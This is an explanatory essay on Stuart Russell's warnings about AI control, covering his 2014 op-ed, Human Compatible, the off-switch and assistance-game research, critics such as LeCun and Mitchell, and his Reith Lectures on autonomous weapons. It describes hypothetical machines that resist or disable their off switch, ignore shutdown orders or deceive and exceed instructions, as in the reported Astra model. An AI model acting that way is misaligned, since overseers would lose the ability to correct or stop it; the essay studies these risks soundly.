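# Stuart Russell's public warnings about AI control and catastrophic risk

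## Who Stuart Russell is and the 2014 op-ed with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek

Stuart Russell is a British-American computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Since late 2013 he has publicly argued that people may build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them, and that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) should work on the problem before it arises. He has made the case most prominently in a newspaper op-ed with three physicists (2014), the book *Human Compatible* (2019), the BBC's Reith Lectures (2021) and testimony to the US Senate (2023).

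Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Russell also calls general-purpose AI, means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at almost all tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that some event kills every human. Russell's "problem of control" is the question of how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves.

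### A question at the back of the textbook

In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his interest in the subject to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist confuses a panel of eminent critics by asking what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell thought the leaders of AI should face a similar question, because they had always aimed for human-level or superhuman machines but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, closes with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which allows for good and bad outcomes and draws no firm conclusion. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries have since used the book.

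In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". His impression was that most people in the field did not care to discuss the long-term effects of major advances. By 2010, when the third edition of the textbook came out, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, but they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 Russell had decided that this was possibly the most important issue facing humanity.

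Russell tried the idea out that November on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people travel faster than light, superior aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked AI because it would help people avoid the first and achieve the next two. He told them that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last.

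### The field in February 2014

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is the fullest record of Russell's views just before the op-ed. The American charity evaluator compiled these notes while looking into the social implications of AI. The tone is calm. Russell expected the effects of AI to be large and probably good on balance, though the possible outcomes varied widely. He also expected a race, because companies could earn billions from marginal improvements. Once the technology existed, he thought, competitors would hurry to improve and deploy it, as states had with nuclear weapons, and regulators would struggle to keep up.

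Russell's main technical worry was the machine's objective. A designer can write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes so that the machine can pick the best one, but nobody knew how to write one that ruled out unacceptable decisions. Training a machine by reward has the same problem, because someone must still define when the reward arrives. Russell cited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip argument", in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. *Human Compatible* develops this worry as the King Midas problem. Russell thought systems that make decisions carried more risk, and more benefit, than systems that only check whether propositions are valid. He also thought advanced AI would be much easier to police than engineered pathogens, because building it would take serious infrastructure and expertise.

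Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why so few AI researchers talked about the risks. The subject looked unserious because for years it had been discussed mostly in science fiction and by a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked technical credentials. Researchers had invested heavily in the promise of AI and sometimes took talk of risk for a technophobic attack. Russell thought they had the trade-off wrong, because society would tolerate AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe. Studying remote dangers also took time away from current projects. He thought the main obstacle was that the field had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

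These are Russell's impressions of his colleagues, and no survey backs them. They do have some outside support from a panel on AI risks that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened a few years earlier. By Russell's account, the panel's primary conclusion was that the technology was too far off to matter yet. He proposed starting small, with a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and some results, and then an approach to government science funders.

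### The op-ed, step by step

*Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp about a superhuman machine intelligence, opened in the United States in April 2014. Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask him about it. On the film's opening weekend, the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by Russell, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In Britain, The Independent later published a lightly edited version as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014). Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* dates the two versions to 19 April and 1 May.

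Russell had told GiveWell that science fiction made the subject look unserious, but he and his co-authors used a science fiction film as the occasion for their op-ed. They warn that dismissing intelligent machines as fiction, though tempting, could be "our worst mistake in history". They argue that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with much more of it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be among the main goals. They conclude that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it could also be the last if people fail to find ways around the dangers.

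In the near term, the op-ed said, militaries were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets, and the UN and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty against them. In the medium term, it said, citing the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation.

On the long term, they begin by arguing that no physical law prevents particles from being organised so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain. Brains are made of matter and they think, so matter can think, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have reached the limit. This argument supports the possibility of a better arrangement, but it does not show how hard that arrangement is to find or when anyone will find it. The claim that current achievements "will probably pale" beside those of the coming decades has weaker support: heavy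 investment, maturing theory, and a list of recent successes such as self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on people's phones.

The op-ed then draws on the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Good thought such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase that Prospect quotes. An explosion requires each improvement to leave the next one roughly as easy to achieve; if each is harder than the last, progress slows. The op-ed doesn't address that premise. It calls an explosive transition "possible", but it also says Good "realised" this, as if it were an established result, and many of Russell's colleagues disagreed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quotes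 the AAAI panel's report, which recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", along with a shared sense that more research would be valuable.

As illustrations, Russell and his co-authors write that one can imagine such machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing scientists, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. Their most important distinction is between AI's short-term impact, which depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact, which depends on whether anyone can. A weapons treaty or a tax policy might help with the first problem without making AI any more controllable.

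The op-ed gives no argument for that second problem. A reader could accept every earlier step and still ask why a very capable machine would do anything its owners did not want. Russell's answer was that its objective could be badly specified. He had told GiveWell this seven weeks earlier, but the op-ed omits it, leaving the conclusion without its main premise. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called value alignment (agreement between a machine's objectives and what people want) the source of the "most convincing argument" for concern. In a short essay for Edge, he wrote that misaligned values in machines more capable than people could lead to "species-ending problems".

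The op-ed compares advanced AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet according to the op-ed this was more or less how it was treating AI. Russell had used the same comparison at Dulwich, with the arrival thirty to fifty years away. As an argument about preparation, it seems to me sound enough in structure, because being decades away is a poor reason to ignore an event that is big enough.

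The comparison also includes two assumptions that a comparison cannot prove: the aliens have announced when they will arrive, and they have purposes of their own. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and people at least try to choose what machines are for. Russell himself points out in *Human Compatible* that AI is much more likely to arrive than aliens, and that people have some say over it.

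Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek complain that "little serious research" was going on outside four non-profit institutes, and ask only that everyone consider what they can do now to improve the odds. They propose no law, pause or budget. Their complaint may well have been accurate, but they had a stake in it. Three of the four men were advisers to one of the institutes, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as CSER noted when it publicised the piece. Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The Independent's notes on the writers mention neither tie.

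### How the press gave the line to Hawking

The Independent's headline named only Hawking, and other outlets followed. Deccan Chronicle's *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credited the "last event" warning to him alone. Haynes's report for the news agency UPI, *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, named Hawking in the headline and his co-authors in the second paragraph. Even the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of four institutes named in the op-ed, described it as Hawking's warning. TED lists the line under his name on a page of quotations.

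The oddest attribution came seven years later, when the BBC's *Reith Lectures 2021* (2021) announced Russell's own lectures, the first of them titled "The Biggest Event in Human History", and credited the sentence to "previous Reith Lecturer Professor Stephen Hawking". A later programme description, BBC Radio 4's *The Biggest Event in Human History*, has Russell saying it "alongside" Hawking. Hawking probably strengthened the association himself by using nearly the same words at the opening of a Cambridge research centre, in a speech published in *LCFI Launch*. If Russell's account of the Dulwich talk is right, the line was his, and he used it there five months before the op-ed.

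The credit shaped the objections. Singularity University, a Californian organisation devoted to fast-moving technologies, coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for any fearful reaction to AGI, which it expected to be almost certainly benevolent. As Singularity Weblog describes it, the term labelled the fear without addressing the question of control. Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and an AI researcher replied in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that the "much-loved genius" had erred. Prospect saw no particular reason to believe Hawking or the entrepreneur Elon Musk on the subject, since neither was an expert in AI. That objection is fair when a physicist speaks alone, but it doesn't apply to the op-ed, because Russell, its second author, wrote the field's textbook.

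Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* highlighted the passage on autonomous weapons to support its campaign to ban them. The response among AI researchers was mixed at best. In the abstract for a later Cambridge talk, hosted by CSER, Russell acknowledged that some in the mainstream dismissed such concerns, but argued that the field needed "a fundamental reorientation".

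### The open letter of January 2015

Russell aimed his next public step at those colleagues. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Russell drafted an open letter and became its first signatory. The letter, which the institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), reuses the op-ed's sentence about civilisation as a product of human intelligence but drops its alarm. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but omits the references to aliens and the last event in history, and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The signatories recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and sum up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

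The detail is in the accompanying paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which goes some way towards the framework Russell had found missing. For the short term they list research on jobs, law and ethics, and four technical problems:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets them does not behave badly anyway;
- security against manipulation by outsiders;
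- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. For the long term, they add research on machines that learn what people value and machines that do not resist being switched off. They justify the spending by comparing it to home insurance, arguing that the chance of human-level AI need only be more than negligible. They also report that people had called the agenda "anti-AI", which supports what Russell told GiveWell about defensiveness. They call it "the duty of AI researchers" to ensure that the impact of AI is beneficial.

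The letter's mild wording attracted people whom the op-ed had not. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included DeepMind's three founders, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the sitting president of AAAI, and Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek. All four people Russell had recommended to GiveWell as contacts also signed. The letter did not contain the claim that AI might end human history, so the 11,000 signatures should not be read as endorsements of that claim.

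Within days, Musk, who had also signed, committed $10 million, saying that he agreed with the leading researchers who thought AI safety was important, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Nearly 300 applicants requested about $100 million in total, according to *AI Risk Why and How*, a set of slides by Krakovna, one of the institute's co-founders. In July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, of which the American funder Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, lists a recommended $342,727 for Russell's own project on machines that learn people's preferences by observing them.

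Russell had expected a few years of groundwork before anyone would fund a full research programme, but private funding came sixteen months after the GiveWell conversation. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the quality of the proposals but warned that the research might not turn out to be useful. It also noticed that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small relative to the work of applying. It found deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "somewhat under-represented" among the winning projects.

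## Human Compatible (2019) and its argument about control

Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, makes the argument that the 2014 op-ed left out. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Russell sets out to show why superintelligence "might be the last event in human history" and to work out how people can prevent that. He wrote for general readers but also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions.

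### From a fixed objective to a machine that resists correction

The main assumption he had in mind is what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, such as winning a game of chess or getting someone to the airport, and the machine finds ways to achieve it. In a 2026 interview, reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that this worked well in laboratories because the machines could do so little. For example, a robot that can only roll around a building and greet visitors is unlikely to do anything unexpected.

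The more freedom a machine has, the more it matters that people will leave things out of its objective. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food, his drink and his family. His wish was clear, but it ignored nearly everything else he cared about. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites one of the book's modern examples, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. An algorithm whose objective is to keep people engaged has an incentive to change their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

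In his 2014 essay for Edge, Russell had made the general point that when an objective covers only some of the variables, a machine will often push the rest to extremes. For example, a self-driving car told to reach an airport as quickly as possible will drive as fast as it can, because its objective leaves out the passenger's concern for noise, fuel and people crossing the road. This omission does little harm if the car's top speed is 50 kilometres per hour, but it can kill someone if the top speed is 240.

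The extreme is not inevitable, because even this objective gives the car a reason to avoid crashes that would stop and delay it. But the objective gives some protection only to variables that happen to affect it.

People could tolerate bad objectives if they could always switch the machine off and try again, but Russell argues that under the standard model they may not be able to. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that is useful for almost any objective, so a machine needs no survival instinct to pursue it. Russell likes to say that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He calls the off switch "really the core of the problem of control", because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too.

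Greater capability therefore makes a wrong objective more dangerous. People notice and correct the failures of a weak machine with a wrong objective, but a stronger machine can find more extreme ways to achieve that objective and is better at preventing people from correcting it.

### Three principles and a game with paperclips

Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes three principles for developers:

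1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine must also give every logically possible preference at least a tiny probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Critics have read Russell's proposal as a plan to load machines with one universal morality, which the book describes as the most common misunderstanding of it. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single set of human values to put into the machine.

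The mathematical version is an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to work that out from what the person does. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour.)

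In slides from a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell gives an example in which a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The machine starts with only the information that the two values add up to 1, and treats every split as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

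If the person were working alone, they should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the machine will infer that they value both almost equally and make 50 more of each, for a total value of 51. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less at first, but it gives the machine a clearer signal and raises the total by about 4.

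The example shows why Russell describes the person as teaching the machine, not just being watched by it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on learning by watching alone. When one action is best for two different goals, a machine that sees it cannot become certain which goal the person has, even if the person acts perfectly rationally. For example, someone who wants coffee and someone who wants breakfast may both start by walking to the kitchen.

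### Why an uncertain machine accepts the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applied the idea to switching a machine off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait so that the person can veto it.

In an example from the book, which Neth reproduces, a digital assistant is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to the user, with every value in that range equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0.

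- **Book at once:** the average of the range is (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = **+10**.
- **Ask first:** the booking is good for the user in 60 per cent of cases, and is then worth +30 on average. In the other 40 per cent the user says no, which is worth 0. The total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = **+18**.

Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because the veto prevents the bad bookings, which would happen 40 per cent of the time and lose 20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and the person always judges correctly, waiting for the person's decision is better than either acting at once or switching itself off. Even a confident machine gains slightly from asking. With a range of −10 to +90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

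The proof requires that the user approve the action exactly when it is good for them. If approval were unrelated to the user's interests, a veto would give the machine no information about whether the action is good for the user, and so no reason to accept the veto.

### What happens when people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the child's judgment is poor. The researchers also prove that a machine certain of a person's preferences should defer only if that person never errs. An uncertain machine should defer if its uncertainty outweighs the person's tendency to err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this work to any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of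 human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

Neth calculates that, in the version with a range of −10 to +90, the machine does better by booking without asking once the user's chance of giving the wrong answer passes about 1.2 per cent. By the same arithmetic, that chance would have to pass about 31 per cent in the first version, where the range is −40 to +60. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a machine becomes more confident as it learns more about its user, and a small chance of human error is then enough to make it stop asking.

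One reply is that a machine shouldn't defer to someone who is probably wrong, and the toddler case supports it. Neth accepts this where the machine's starting beliefs are reasonable, but points out that nobody knows how to guarantee they are. The machine's uncertainty about human preferences was meant to spare people from writing down a correct objective. If deference depends on correct starting beliefs, people have to write those down instead, which may be just as hard.

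Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines programmers' mistakes. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the user prefers. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50. It then takes the risky option whatever the user says. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the user can gain from the game. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore that too.

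If programmers hard-wire the machine to obey a shutdown order, the user can again expect a gain, averaging 0.9. But the machine may avoid situations where the order would reach it, if it can. Carey therefore asks for a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could fit within Russell's framework. He objects to the hope that uncertainty alone will make a machine safe, and his example is hard to answer on that point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not cover cases where something else has gone wrong, which is when an off switch is most useful.

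Neth also questions whether real machines will reason as the theorem requires. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may sometimes prefer not to learn more. Perfect updating on evidence is computationally intractable, and nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. A proof that relies on strong assumptions may apply only to machines that will never exist, but weaker assumptions prove very little. Russell's phrase "provably beneficial" overstates what the theorem shows, though the theorem does give designers a good reason to keep machines uncertain.

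### From a handful of goals to Minecraft and language models

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell again co-authored, moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans.

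A standard reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error, failed at first. The assistant lost points for wrong blocks and rarely knew which blocks were right, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action by training a neural network to predict the house and the person's next move. The assistant used those predictions to search through possible plans, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. They trained it with a simulated person based partly on 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

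Working with the simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's block-placing and block-breaking moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent and barely reduced the person's moves. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They were especially impressed that the new assistant learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

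The Minecraft experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues are good evidence that assistance games can work on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about control, because nobody has an exact description of human preferences. Each Minecraft house had an exact blueprint, so the researchers could count precisely how far a building was from the goal during training. They left applying the method to language models for future work.

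*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) takes up part of that work. Its assistant, built on a language model, keeps a list of guesses about what the user wants. Before acting, it estimates how much an answer from the user would improve the result, and asks only if the gain outweighs the bother to the user. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the harder they reasoned. The test used language models as the users and measured helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether such an assistant would accept being switched off when the stakes were high.

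*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-wrote, gives the first efficient methods with a performance guarantee for repeated versions of these games. Over many rounds, the person and the machine earn on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Many real tasks may be easier than this worst case, but even with a shared goal and no programming errors, a person and a machine may have no practical way to guarantee the best result.

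### LeCun, Mitchell and whether the danger is real

Other critics doubted that the danger existed. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct or urge to dominate. Russell, Bengio and Zador took part in an argument that followed in the comments under a Facebook post and continued into October. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

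Russell replied with a minimal version of his coffee argument, in which a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and a button disables that person. Pressing the button is part of the machine's best plan, however small the chance of being switched off, and this requires no instinct. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that people could add new safeguards when problems appeared, much as societies pass laws. Russell cited LeCun's own employer, Facebook, arguing that it had stopped maximising clicks because they were the wrong objective, but only after the system had reached billions of people.

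Russell's toy example is valid, but it shows only the best plan in a world with that button and that reward. LeCun's approach of fixing problems as they appear has worked for most technologies, but it depends on the early mistakes being survivable and on the machine allowing repairs. Russell's argument about the off switch gives a reason to doubt that the machine would allow them.

LeCun also thought the discussion premature. He wrote that until someone had a visible path to autonomous AI of any real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (The Next Web, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*, 2019). That objection looks weaker now. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and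 more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered the book in a New York Times essay that October, "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'". She doubted that a machine could surpass the generality of human intelligence while keeping a computer's speed and precision. She also argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain the machine. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute similarly wrote in Nature that he struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's imaginary machine, which removes acid from the oceans and suffocates humanity in the process.

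Russell already answers this in the book, drawing on Bostrom, by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine might understand that people object to suffocating and still have an objective that gives their objection no weight. Mitchell could reply that such a machine isn't truly intelligent, but then the disagreement is partly about what "intelligent" means, since a machine could do great harm without meeting her definition. The Astra case lends some support to Russell, because a more advanced model turned out to be less trustworthy than its predecessors, and some to LeCun, because the developer found the problem before release.

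### Russell's regret about the word "alignment"

Russell discussed the cancelled model in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, an autumn 2026 interview in The Information. "I think it's about time," he said of OpenAI's decision. According to InternetUA, he also said that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had taken it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what humans want, a goal he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

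The book had already said much the same, although the headline makes this sound like a retreat. Its second principle has the machine start out uncertain, and in the off-switch game the remaining uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Russell has given up only a word that he did much to popularise, including in his 2015 interview with Quanta.

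## The 2021 Reith Lectures and whether scientists must warn

Two years after publishing *Human Compatible*, Russell took its argument to a much larger audience in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. The BBC has broadcast the lectures almost every year since 1948 to help the public understand and debate important issues. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series. Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist chosen to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement by his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He gave four lectures in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle that autumn, and Radio 4 broadcast them weekly in December.

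In *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, Russell said that the media covered AI widely but that chances to explain it in depth were rare. He hoped to start a conversation about questions "in which every human being has a stake".

### What Russell told a general audience

In the first lecture, according to BBC Radio 4, Russell traced the idea of AI back to Aristotle and explained why success in AI might be the last event in human history. He also described what people could gain. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* reports his estimate that general-purpose AI could raise the world's GDP about tenfold, which it equates to $14 quadrillion. The $14 quadrillion must be a total over many years, since ten times the world's annual output is only about $1 quadrillion.

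He illustrated the standard model with a household robot that has to feed the children and finds the fridge empty. The robot then notices the cat, but doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value far outweighs its nutritional value. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a reviewer who attended, praised Russell for avoiding both easy optimism and doom. But the reviewer asked why anyone would want one machine to design bridges, cook dinner and run elections, when separate tools might do.

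The third lecture was about work. Russell argued that new technology at first creates jobs, because it lowers prices and people buy more, but that once people have all they want, further improvements only reduce the number of workers. He pointed out that machines put tens of millions of horses out of work in the early twentieth century, and that the horses' new job was "to be pet food and glue". He suggested investing more in the humanities and the arts, and giving more status and pay to people whose work is helping others, such as tutors, counsellors and carers.

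In the last lecture Russell repeated his three principles. According to the BBC's *AI* (2021), he gave menus, market research and democracy as everyday examples of finding out what people want instead of assuming it. He also rejected the idea of an AI arms race. Fighting over general-purpose AI, he said, would be as pointless as arguing over who has more digital copies of a newspaper, because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. The comparison holds for a machine that improves crop yields, but not for weapons, which are worth more to an army when its enemy has none.

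### Weapons that need no supervision

Russell's second lecture was about autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack people without human supervision. He complained that the *Terminator* films had led people to think of these weapons as science fiction. "They're not. You can buy them today," he said. His example was the Kargu 2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, whose maker advertised that it could pick targets by face recognition. The BBC cites a UN report that the drone hunted down people in Libya in 2020.

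Russell had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for years. In 2017 he narrated and helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people for political ends. That November, campaigners showed it at a UN meeting in Geneva where governments were discussing these weapons. By Russell's account, the Russian ambassador there had dismissed the subject as science fiction, 20 or 30 years away.

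Russell explains why these weapons worry him in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Private owners have more than 100 million Kalashnikov rifles, he said, but each rifle needs a person to carry it, and a million soldiers need perhaps ten million others to support them. Autonomous weapons need no one to supervise them, so a small group could launch a million at once. He therefore considers them weapons of mass destruction. He said one truckload could kill a million people, while the Blitz killed 50,000 to 60,000.

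He also argued that the killing would be cheap. By his figures, armies in the Second World War fired about 3,000 bullets for every person who died, which would cost about $1,000 today. Russell gave no price for the drones, but if one in four killed someone, each would have to cost less than $250 to kill more cheaply than the bullets. His $1,000 leaves out the guns, aircraft and soldiers, however, so a more expensive drone could still be a cheaper way to kill.

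The claim that a truck could carry a million lethal drones is harder to accept. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would fit only if each were roughly the size of a hen's egg. The Kargu 2 is evidence that autonomous weapons exist, but killing on the scale Russell describes would take much smaller drones or a great many trucks.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had used a similar example for the opposite purpose in his 2014 Edge essay *The Myth Of AI*. He imagined cheap, 3-D-printed assassination drones and thought it did not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them out. The drone itself was the danger, he argued, and worrying about the algorithm distracted people from controlling the hardware. That seems right for a few drones, but the algorithm matters a great deal for a million, because without it they would need a million pilots.

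Others defend autonomous weapons as more accurate than soldiers. Pinker told Russell that people should compare them with the artillery, bombing and tank battles that have killed millions, not with an idealised present. Russell agreed there was some truth in this. He had found it odd that Human Rights Watch, which exists because of what human soldiers do, campaigned against the machines by arguing that soldiers behave better. Russell himself objects that the weapons could let a few people kill huge numbers, a danger that greater accuracy doesn't remove. But this objection is much weaker against, for example, a single expensive missile that chooses among warships.

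Keith Scott of De Montfort University criticised the lecture in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a paper for a conference on cyber warfare. He objected that the BBC had promised a talk on the future role of AI in warfare but broadcast a case against one kind of weapon, made by a campaigner with no military experience. By his timing, Russell spoke for almost 43 minutes, while the three questioners who worked in defence had less than five minutes between them. Scott thought Western forces were much more likely to use AI for supplies, planning and sorting information, none of which Russell discussed.

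The complaint about balance is partly fair, though a lecture need not present both sides as a debate would. Radio 4 also made a companion series, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, which included the defence specialist Ulrike Franke discussing the same subject. Scott calls the threat "currently non-existent", although he had already mentioned the Kargu 2's use in Libya.

His more serious objection is that Russell wants to stop all research. He argues that hostile states would ignore such a ban and that it would prevent anyone from developing defences. The BBC's *AI in warfare* (2021) describes Russell's proposal as a system of global control, which need not ban all research. The treaty against biological weapons, for example, allows research on protection against them. But some states have cheated on that treaty, and small drones are easier to build in secret than most weapons.

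### Rutherford's moonshine

When Russell warned about drones, he could point to a product on sale. He had no such evidence for superintelligence, so he gave another reason to take it seriously in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment on Lanier's essay.

When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that superhuman AI was centuries away, Russell replied with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and someone's discovery of how to do it may be a matter of hours. He told the story again in another essay for Edge and in 2016.

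One failed denial does not show that experts' denials are unreliable in general. A fair test would also count the denials that proved correct and the promises that failed. AI has had plenty of failed promises. Lanier describes its "AI winters", when disappointment followed hype and damaged careers and companies.

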